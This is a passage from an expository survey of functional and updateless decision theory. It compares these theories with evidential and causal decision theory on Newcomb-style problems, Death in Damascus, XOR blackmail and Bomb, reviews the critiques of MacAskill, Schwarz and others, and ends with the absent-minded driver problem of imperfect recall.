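An FDT agent needs a probability distribution P and a graph G. Arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it, as in a causal graph, but some nodes stand for the outputs of functions. One node could stand for 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336. Another stands for the output of the agent's own decision function. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to the agent's act and to the forecast, from the forecast to the opaque box, and from the act and the box to the payoff.

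To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets the function node to "one box" and recalculates everything downstream. The act becomes one-boxing and the probability of a full box becomes 0.99, so the expected utility is $990,000. The agent then sets the node to "two boxes", which lowers the probability of a full box to 0.01 and gives $11,000. One-boxing scores higher, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking problem, no arrow runs from the function node to the lesion, so the probability of cancer is the same for both outputs and the agent smokes.

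With V for utility, x for what the agent has observed and a for an action, the three rules choose as follows:

EDT: argmaxₐ E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

CDT: argmaxₐ E(V | Obs = x, do(Act = a))

FDT: argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to conditioning. Inside the FDT formula, FDT(P, G, x) names a node. The agent can refer to this node without knowing its value, using the same self-referential technique as UDT.

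FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It intervenes on the output of a function instead of a physical act, and it uses the observation x only to select which node to set, without conditioning on x. In the full-box version of transparent Newcomb, an agent that sees a full box sets its function's output for that observation. It reasons that if this output were to take both boxes, it would probably have seen an empty box, so it leaves the small box behind.

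Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe FDT as a successor to timeless decision theory and a generalisation of UDT. It takes the idea of setting the output of a computation from timeless decision theory, though the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached the same idea independently. Like UDT, it does not update on observations. FDT uses an explicit graph to represent the consequences of each output, which Dai had left to a "mathematical intuition" module. The formula chooses one output for one input, as UDT 1.0 does. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, as UDT 1.1 does, but they think the difference matters only in some multi-agent problems.

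### The twin

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against a psychological twin in a separate room who reasons exactly as it does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that its twin cooperates, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. CDT twins both defect, by the same dominance argument as in Newcomb's problem, and each gets $1,000. In the FDT agent's graph, both twins' acts are downstream of the same function node. Setting the node to "cooperate" yields $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" yields $1,000, so the agent cooperates.

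*Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a forum post, says that an agent's control over what happens in another room can seem magical because people assume "you" refers to a single physical copy of your algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the dominance argument for defecting. They argue that changing the agent's act while holding the twin's fixed is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 although 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. A defender of CDT can answer that the agent's act is a physical event that has no effect on the twin. Each side's notion of dominance assumes its own way of imagining alternatives, so dominance cannot settle which way is right.

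### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper drew another standard problem from an old story. Death meets you in Damascus and says he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death decided yesterday which city to visit, based on a perfect prediction of where you will be, and you die if he finds you. In Soares and Levinstein's version, you value survival at $1,000.

Death will be wherever you are, so staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1. EDT and FDT agents both stay. The EDT agent gets these values by conditioning on each act, and the FDT agent gets them because the entry in Death's appointment book depends on its decision function.

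CDT is unstable here. An agent who expects to stay with probability s must also expect Death to be in Damascus with probability s. CDT then scores staying at 1,000(1 − s) and fleeing at 1,000s − 1. At s = 0.9 the scores are 100 and 899, so CDT recommends fleeing. But once the agent expects to flee, staying scores higher. The philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have the agent keep revising s until the two scores are equal, which happens at s = 0.5005. Joyce then permits either act, while Arntzenius takes CDT to settle only what the agent should believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that the agent decides by flipping a mental coin with this bias, and that Death can predict the outcome. The agent then pays for the journey just under half the time and always dies.

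The wasted dollar is a smaller problem than the scores themselves, which are about $500 for each act at the point of balance even though the agent knows it will certainly die. Arif Ahmed devised a case that exploits this mismatch. Travel is now free, but for $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin, which Death can predict no better than chance. Without the coin the agent will certainly die, and with it the agent has an even chance of living, so the coin is worth $499 after its cost. CDT also scores the coin at $499, but it scores the better of staying and fleeing at $500 or more. The agent therefore refuses to buy the coin, which is hard to defend.

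Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they add a case in which the best act is causally dominated. For $1,001 you can climb Mount Olympus. If Death meets you there you may talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you, for a net gain of $500. If he goes elsewhere you survive, but the climb leaves you $1 worse off than if you had died in a city for nothing. Wherever Death is waiting, either city is better than the mountain:

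| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

EDT and FDT agents climb and get $500. A CDT agent stays in one of the cities and gets nothing. Any standard version of CDT gives this result, because it relies only on the same dominance argument that supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who finds that argument conclusive should also accept the result here.

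### XOR blackmail

EDT gives the right answer in all the Damascus cases, so FDT needs a different kind of problem to show its advantage over EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to rely on the smoking lesion. The agent in that problem has to be unsure of its own desires, and they call the problem "badly confused". Instead they use XOR blackmail, a domestic version of the Evidential Blackmail problem. ("XOR" is a logician's term for "exactly one of the two".)

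This time the rumour is that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000, and the honest predictor writes to ask you for $1,000. As before, the predictor sends the letter only if the house is clean and you will pay, or if it is infested and you will refuse.

An EDT agent pays, for the same reason as in the earlier problem. A CDT agent holds its probability of termites fixed, so it sees paying as losing another $1,000 and refuses. An FDT agent compares the two outputs its function could give on receiving the letter. If t is the prior probability of termites, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t), since it receives the letter only when the house has no termites. An agent that would refuse has an expected loss of $1,000,000t, which is lower, so the FDT agent refuses.

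CDT and FDT agents would nevertheless disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose the house is infested and the letter has come. The CDT agent thinks that if it had paid, it would have lost $1,001,000, which means the infallible predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent thinks that if it were going to pay, the letter would never have arrived. These accounts are easy to confuse, and Soares and Levinstein do so when they have their FDT agent reason that paying when there are termites would cost $1,001,000, an outcome the predictor's rule excludes. The mistake does not affect their conclusion.

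### Separating the two ideas

FDT changes two features of CDT at once, so it is not obvious which change is responsible for which verdict. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate them by adding a node for the agent's policy to the graph, alongside the node for its act. They classify theories along two axes. One separates updateful theories, which here evaluate acts, from updateless ones, which evaluate policies. On the other, a theory is evidential if it conditions, causal if it intervenes in a graph of physical causes, and functional if it intervenes in a graph that also includes logical dependence. Writing d for the act, o for the observation and π for the policy, they get six theories:

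| Theory | Expected utility | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U \| d, o) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E(U \| do(d), o), causal graph | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E(U \| do(d), o), logical graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E(U \| π) | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E(U \| do(π)), causal graph | One box | One box | Defect |
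| FDT | E(U \| do(π)), logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Only the three updateless theories leave the small box in transparent Newcomb, so FDT's verdict there comes from its updatelessness and does not require a special notion of dependence. Updateless CDT takes one box even in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because the agent's policy is in place before the forecast and physically influences it. It still defects against a twin, because physically changing one player's policy would not change the other's, even though both policies come from the same source code. An intervention on the policy can affect both players only in a graph that includes logical dependence.

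MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier proposal for updateful FDT. Updateful FDT differs from EDT in XOR blackmail, where it refuses to pay. Updateless EDT is more of a challenge to FDT because it gives the same verdict as FDT in every column. For example, it refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, since an agent's policy is no evidence of termites. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and that the two differ only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Demski and colleagues' formula for UDT 1.1 has the same form as updateless EDT, although MacDermott and colleagues think Dai intended a kind of dependence closer to FDT's.

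The substitution is attractive because the theories differ in whether observation or experiment could supply what the agent needs to know. In principle, an EDT agent could find the probabilities it needs by watching similar agents face the same problem. For CDT, an experimenter could randomly assign acts to such agents, provided that the predictor could not foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign policies instead. FDT requires the agent to know what would happen if a computation returned a different output everywhere at once, and nobody knows of an experiment that would show this. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem".

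### Where the graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares build on the work of Judea Pearl, who explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. They acknowledge that they have no comparable method for inferring subjunctive dependence, so their formula takes the graph as given.

In a case devised by the philosopher Andy Egan, the right choice can depend on the graph, and the story leaves open which graph is correct. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without psychopaths, but you would much rather live in a world with them than die, and you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Soares and Levinstein suggest that being a psychopath consists in how you would act, so the trait is downstream of your decision function and you should not press. They accept that one could also model the trait as something that acts on you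 from outside, like a lesion. Your output then has no effect on whether you are a psychopath, and you might do well to press if you thought beforehand that you were unlikely enough to be one.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an alternative that replaces the graph with a search for proofs about what each output would imply, but that method has its own difficulties.

### Supposing the impossible

If a function returns "one box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity. Asking what would happen if it returned "two boxes" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that such suppositions are not useful. He argues that the nearest world in which that sum comes out differently would have radically different mathematics and therefore different physics, perhaps with no atoms,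 so imagining it does not help anyone choose between boxes. He also rejects some of FDT's verdicts, including one that has an agent knowingly take a box with a bomb in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a forecast would differ, and that people do this whenever they think about how others predict them. But the mathematician does not yet know which possibility is the contradiction, while an FDT agent may be almost certain what its function returns and still have to suppose that it returns something else.

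In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek offers a way around the difficulty. He points out that "the agent's algorithm" can work like "the tallest person in the room", picking out different things in different circumstances. You might have had a different algorithm, so it is possible that your algorithm, whichever it is, returns "two boxes". This reading suits most people, who do not know what algorithm they follow. Kocurek argues that it preserves FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. The twin case is harder because, if you had followed a different algorithm, it does not obviously follow that your twin would have done so too. Updateless CDT defects for this reason.

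Kocurek accepts that an artificial agent which knows its own source code may still have to suppose something impossible. Schwarz worried that probabilities under such a supposition might break the laws of probability, for example by making a statement and its negation both certain. To avoid this, Kocurek distinguishes the agent's word "not" from the theorist's. The agent supposes that its words mean something slightly different, while the theorist's probabilities still add up to one. Which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and Kocurek has no general rule for deciding.

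### Which algorithm is running?

Even with a theory of impossible suppositions, an FDT agent would need to know which physical systems compute its function. MacAskill argues that no fact determines which ones do. His example is a foreign calculator identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means "negative" abroad, the machine computes the negative of each sum, but if it means "positive", the machine runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. Nothing inside the machine determines which reading is correct. By the same reasoning, whether Omega's simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on how we choose to read its symbols.

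This example is weaker than the general argument. Anyone who knows the translation can work out one display from the other, and that seems to be enough for an FDT agent, because a forecast in a strange notation would still vary with the agent's output. The more serious problem is that translations are too easy to find. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if its physical states can be matched to the algorithm's steps, and with enough ingenuity many systems can be matched to many algorithms. Some part of the US economy might match the agent's decision function, and the agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined a different choice. A defender of FDT needs a principled limit on which matchings count.

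In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski replied that FDT was partly vague by design, as an umbrella term for several theories, and that UDT is precise for single-player games with fully specified possible moves and observations. He added that other theories are similarly indeterminate, including EDT when an agent is a program that can prove what it will do. This is true, but unlike an FDT agent, an EDT agent facing an ordinary Newcomb problem does not have to decide what counts as running its algorithm. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post from July 2026, grants that FDT may be underdefined and argues that well-defined variants can achieve what it was meant to achieve.

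### Near-copies and crude predictors

Real predictors and opponents are rarely exact copies of the agent. Soares and Levinstein want an agent that supposes a different output for its own algorithm to also suppose different outputs for similar algorithms, but they have no theory of similarity. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Their payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate.

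An FDT agent also needs to know why its opponent matches it 80% of the time. Suppose the opponent computes the agent's function with probability w and otherwise acts independently. Cooperating then beats defecting by 2w − 1, so an FDT agent cooperates if w is above one half. The opponent just described is equivalent to one with w = 0.6 who tosses a fair coin the rest of the time, so the agent cooperates with it. Another opponent might match the agent just as often only because the two had a similar upbringing. In that case w is 0 and an FDT agent defects, while an EDT agent with no further evidence cooperates with both opponents.

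Degrees of dependence also help with another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a series of cases that gradually turn a lesion into a full predictor, and finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could alter the right choice. If w rises gradually along the series, so does the advantage of cooperating or one-boxing, and the best act switches at some point, as it can under any rule that compares expected utilities. This assumes that w has a definite value, and Soares and Fallenstein note that even an exact copy of an algorithm would be hard to recognise if it were written in another programming language or deliberately disguised.

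MacAskill adds that most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, Omega could do better than chance by asking where you come from. An FDT agent would apparently treat this as only a correlation and take both boxes. Demski suggests that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in this case, which agrees with Neal's view of predictors who sort people into categories. But one-boxers also tend to end up richer when Omega predicts by nationality, so supporters who accept two-boxing here cannot defend one-boxing elsewhere just by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer.

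## What it means for one decision rule to do better than another

Supporters of FDT say that agents who follow it get more of what they want. One-boxers had long made a similar point with a taunt, which David Lewis reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981): if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? This argument from results has three premises: that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, that the comparison is fair because the two groups differ only in how they choose, and that good results are the measure of a rational choice. Lewis, who was a two-boxer, and later defenders of CDT have replies to all three.

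### Riches and opportunities

Two-boxers accept that one-boxers are richer on average but dispute what this shows. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between two game-show contestants, Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. The predictor is right 90% of the time. If they played many times, the opaque box would be full in 90% of Erica's games and 10% of Chloe's. The average winnings from each choice would be:

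| | Box full in 90% of games (Erica's) | Box full in 10% of games (Chloe's) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares her $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe objects that Erica had more money in front of her, and thinks a fair comparison stays within one column, where taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more.

Chloe then uses Erica's argument against EDT. In an earlier round with transparent boxes, a contestant, Fred, saw the million and took only that, leaving $1,000 behind, while Erica found her large box empty. Fred ended up richer, but Erica agrees that he chose badly. She explains that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice. Her answer is consistent, but it means that being richer indicates rationality only among people with the same evidence.

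In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells uses a case called Bluecomb to challenge the fairness of the comparison. The boxes are as before, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else takes both, the one-boxers will get rich while giving up $1,000 each time. Their wealth doesn't show that they chose well. Wells thinks that if Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and rewards some neural property that one-boxers tend to have, this property plays the same role as blue eyes. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an agent can get the million in Newcomb's problem by predictably taking one box, whereas no choice will turn anyone's eyes blue. This answer assumes that agents have some control over the prediction, which defenders of CDT deny.

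Wells does accept results as evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities, and offers a case of this kind in which EDT does worse than CDT. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. A predictor forecasts which the agent will choose and then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay. Otherwise, another coin toss determines whether it is on. Before choosing whether to pay for the box, the agent may look at the light or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

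Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, an EDT agent reasons that paying $3,000 means the box holds the cheque, for a net gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-third chance of the bill and an expected gain of $2,667. If the light is off, paying loses $3,667 in expectation and taking the box for free is certain to lose $4,000. The agent would therefore pay whether the light was on or off, and lose $2,000 on average. It can foresee this, so it spends $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average, including the $2,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Both agents had the same chance of the cheque, so unequal opportunities cannot explain the gap. An updateless agent would do as well as the CDT agent, because always taking the box for free is the best policy under its prior. The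 case is therefore an objection to updateful EDT but not to FDT.

Chloe also wants to keep some connection between rationality and results. She first proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the same series of games. This favours two-boxing, but it makes both choices irrational in a game with two doors, where $100 is behind whichever door the predictor expects the player not to open. The predictor is right 80% of the time, so either door yields $20 on average when the other would have yielded $80. CDT is unstable in Death in Damascus for a similar reason. After revising her proposal, Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, rather than how much it has.

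Lewis considered the argument from one-boxers' riches a standoff. Two-boxers believe that the predictor set the money aside for irrational people, but one-boxers need not accept that this could happen, unless it came as a surprise to the people choosing. Suppose a predictor announced that it would leave a million for anyone it expected to make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. The announcement would make that choice excellent news, so EDT would count it as rational, which is a contradiction. One-boxers can therefore treat their riches as evidence of rationality, and two-boxers can deny it, without either side being inconsistent.

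Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares the dispute to a disagreement about what an experiment should vary and what it should hold fixed. If we vary the act in Newcomb's problem and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory the agent follows, the prediction changes too, and theories that recommend taking one box earn far more. Greene favours testing theories, and points out that EDT fails this test when the boxes are transparent. The comparison clarifies the disagreement, but a defender of CDT can still insist that the act is the right thing to vary.

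### Fair problems

Any decision theory will do badly if someone sets out to punish the people who use it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks the action whose name comes first alphabetically. It would beat every rival if a predictor rewarded only the people who use it, but that would be no reason to adopt it.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. This excludes a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to followers of EDT, since the payment depends on how they reach their decisions. It also excludes one who pays people for what they would do in a different problem. It includes Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds only to the choice it predicts, whatever the agent's reasons. They say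 they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the definition is unfinished. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any agent that acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but an FDT agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may win. This seems unfair to FDT, and the right comparison would test a CDT agent against a copy of itself. They do not know a general way to convert such problems from one theory to another.

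Schwarz, who reviewed their paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the definition of fairness is tailored to FDT. A defender of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. The definition rules out rewards for alphabetical order, but it cannot serve as a neutral test between CDT and FDT until both sides agree on what counts as depending on the agent's behaviour.

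### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known case against FDT. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

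CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, reasoning that if its function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. A policy of taking Right costs $100, while taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of being burned to death. Left has the higher expected utility unless the agent considers such a death at least as bad as losing $10²⁶, which is far more money than exists.

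MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what state the world is in and what each action will get you, you should take the action with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle in Bomb. MacAskill says a similar principle for near-certainty would do just as well, in response to the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of such things. A drawback of the principle is that it also requires Parfit's hitchhiker to keep the $1,000 on reaching town.

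In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski argued that taking Left is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. He held that a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that whole set-up. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, all but about one find the box empty and save $100. However, MacAskill's case is about the one who sees a bomb, knows it is the exception, and gains nothing from the others' savings.

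Another commenter pointed out that the story does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. An updateless agent with this policy would almost always save $100 and would never burn. Bomb is a problem for FDT only if the predictor simulated an agent who saw a bomb.

### Blackmail and other rare cases

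Schwarz makes a similar objection with lower stakes. You can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz says of course you should pay, since not being blackmailed is no longer an option.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. The FDT agent's choice depends on how often she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. If she makes this error 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $900, so the agent refuses even after receiving the letter. Above 0.1% it would pay. (They give 0.011% as a rate at which it pays, evidently a slip for 0.11%.) If the demand is $1 and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses only if the error rate is below one in a million. Such cases are therefore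 rarer than Schwarz's account suggests, but they still exist.

A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that nearly all of the situations in which FDT does worse are impossible with a perfect predictor, and that with an imperfect one they are less likely than those in which it does better. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He preferred to compare the theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent got into them, and by that test CDT usually does better. He acknowledged that he could not prove his test was the right one.

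In another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have children. You know that having them would make you miserable, and you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and happy. One commenter objected that for the father to reason this way, his own father must have faced the same choice, and so on back forever. Another said that the comparison is uneven, because only the FDT agent's existence depends on its own theory's advice. That seems right, since the CDT agent is happy thanks to a father who did not follow CDT, but it does not show that the FDT agent's choice is sensible for someone who already exists.

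Schwarz also suggests that we could get much of what FDT offers by changing what agents care about. A proud CDT agent who would rather ruin the blackmailer than pay is a poor target, and one who cares about its twin will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise. One commenter complained that the proposal blurs the distinction between goals and strategies, which leaves no standard for judging decision theories. This objection matters less to someone who just wants to build an agent that does well.

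### Judging acts and judging policies

MacAskill thinks that much of the dispute comes from confusing how to judge acts with how to choose them. A good standard for judging acts need not be a good procedure for choosing them. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. He proposes "global CDT", which judges acts, characters and rules separately by their expected effects. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because others can tell what sort of person you are. Which procedure is best depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for instance, it would be better to follow another theory.

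Others divide the subject in similar ways. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Cole Wyeth distinguishes action theory, which looks for the best action, from policy theory, which looks for the best policy when the environment may read it, and agent theory, which covers how to build a physical agent with limited computing power. A critic in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* draws a stricter line, holding that decision theory is only about which decisions are sensible, and that desirable dispositions and the programming of AI are separate topics. A commenter objected that this wins the argument by definition.

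Global CDT can explain why the hitchhiker's willingness to pay is a good trait, since the driver responds to it. Counterfactual mugging is harder to explain this way when the agent first hears of the game after losing the toss. By then a disposition to pay can have no good effects, unless we judge it from a time before the toss, as UDT does.

### Putting a procedure into a problem

Demski argued in 2026 that the compromise rests on a poor definition of a decision problem. Someone who thinks of decision theory as advice considers an agent at one moment, with certain beliefs, preferences and available actions. Demski calls this a decision-point. Someone who thinks of it as design asks how a decision procedure performs in a given situation. For the designer, a procedure is a function from decision-points to actions, and a decision problem is a function that takes a procedure and returns a utility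 and a record of what happened, possibly with some randomness.

A decision problem can call the procedure several times, including on situations that never occur, as Omega does, but it has no access to the procedure's code. This restriction rules out problems that reward agents simply for following EDT, so it captures part of what Yudkowsky and Soares meant by fairness. It still allows problems that punish everyone who acts like a particular FDT agent, because the problem could contain that agent's code.

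The definition lets us check whether a procedure fits a problem as described. In the earlier smoking lesion example, a smoker had the lesion with probability 0.8. But every CDT agent smokes, with or without the lesion, so in a population of CDT agents a smoker would have the lesion with probability 0.5. A CDT agent that knows it would smoke regardless must either disbelieve the statistics or think they don't apply to it. Demski considers it unfair to give a procedure false beliefs and then fault its answer, and calls a problem calibrated for a procedure when the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when agents use that procedure.

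One of at least two ways to make this precise is observation calibration, which requires, roughly, that the agent's beliefs match the probabilities the problem really produces, conditional on what the agent observes. The observation can be one that Omega only imagines. Transparent Newcomb passes this test because Omega's rule for filling the large box works with any procedure. A CDT agent, for example, gets an empty box and correctly believes that it is empty. The smoking lesion fails for CDT because no rule that works with any procedure would produce the stated statistics.

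Subjective-state calibration requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across all the occasions on which it is consulted, including imaginary ones. The usual version of transparent Newcomb does not meet this requirement, because Omega may consult an agent who is sure it sees an empty box when the real box is full. We can fix this by specifying that the agent knows it may exist only in Omega's imagination. The agent then has the information it needs to choose well while updating on what it sees, much as in Neal's argument about simulations.

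Demski leans toward observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he allows that the two conditions may turn out to be equally general. If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average performance, UDT's choices are optimal in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging, and there is no separate question that CDT answers correctly. However, someone who accepts the compromise can reject average performance as a standard for acts, just as two-boxers reject it in the argument from results.

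Demski therefore adds an argument about what an agent is. We recognise agents in nature by how their parts and behaviour serve shared purposes, so good advice should not set one of an agent's decisions against another. Advising the hitchhiker to promise now and break the promise later creates such a conflict. Demski leaves room for an agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because it cares only about the world it is actually in. Such an agent treats the result of the toss as partly a question about what matters to it, though he has not worked out the details.

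UDT's optimality requires a prior. A decision-point contains the agent's present beliefs, which are enough for EDT and, with causal information added, for CDT. It does not contain the prior, so UDT must supply one. For each observation-calibrated problem, some UDT procedure does best, but no single UDT procedure is best for all of them. Needing a prior is a small drawback for an agent like AIXI, which has one built in. It is a larger drawback if the agent may later describe the world in terms that its prior lacked.

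### Imposing a rule on a population

Demski and Greene would both test a decision theory by giving it to agents and seeing how well they do. Sjölander makes this precise from the point of view of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education. He measures a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility if an intervention made everyone follow d.

Sjölander also proposes a new rule, personal decision theory. An agent that follows it chooses the act that it expects to have the best effects for itself in particular, whereas EDT and CDT agents, as he defines them, use averages for the population they belong to. He proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other rule if the beliefs that the agents' theory uses are correct and the theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least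 as well as EDT.

For example, suppose that 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% would be better off abstaining, with utility 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke and average utility would be 0.7. If everyone followed personal decision theory, each person would choose correctly and the average would be 1. This result relies on a strong assumption, because correct beliefs here mean that each person knows exactly how each option would turn out for them.

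Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, since the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Sjölander assumes a predictor accurate enough that EDT agents take one box, while agents that follow CDT or personal decision theory take both. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT does better if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, which the intervention leaves unchanged, Δ is zero and CDT agents get $1,000 more than EDT agents. If the theory determines the forecast, Δ is 1, and EDT agents get $1,000,000 while CDT agents get $1,000. A policy-maker who knew only that the predictor had been right 99% of the time could not tell which theory to teach.

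## Decisions by agents with copies or lost memories

An agent may use the same decision procedure several times in one problem, even without a predictor. It may forget a choice and then face it again, or someone may copy it and put the same question to each copy. Such an agent can know everything about its situation except which copy it is or which moment it is in. Both classical rules are hard to apply here, because the probability of being in a given position may depend on what the agent tends to do, and one way of choosing may take effect in several places. Reasoning about this kind of uncertainty is called anthropic or self-locating reasoning. Dai (2023) recalls in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that it was his original reason for thinking in an updateless direction.

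Ordinary software can be in the same position. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions an AI system that takes over from a human driver after a major error but may not store information about that driver. It also describes a recommendation program that runs on many phones, which have to act for a day without contacting one another.

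### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he takes neither he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has passed the other.

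Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. Drivers who follow this plan reach the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he is, continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. He therefore maximises

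0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which gives p = 1/3. This seems to be worth 1.8, against 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But a driver who always reasons this way averages only 1. He has learned nothing that he did not expect to learn, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit.

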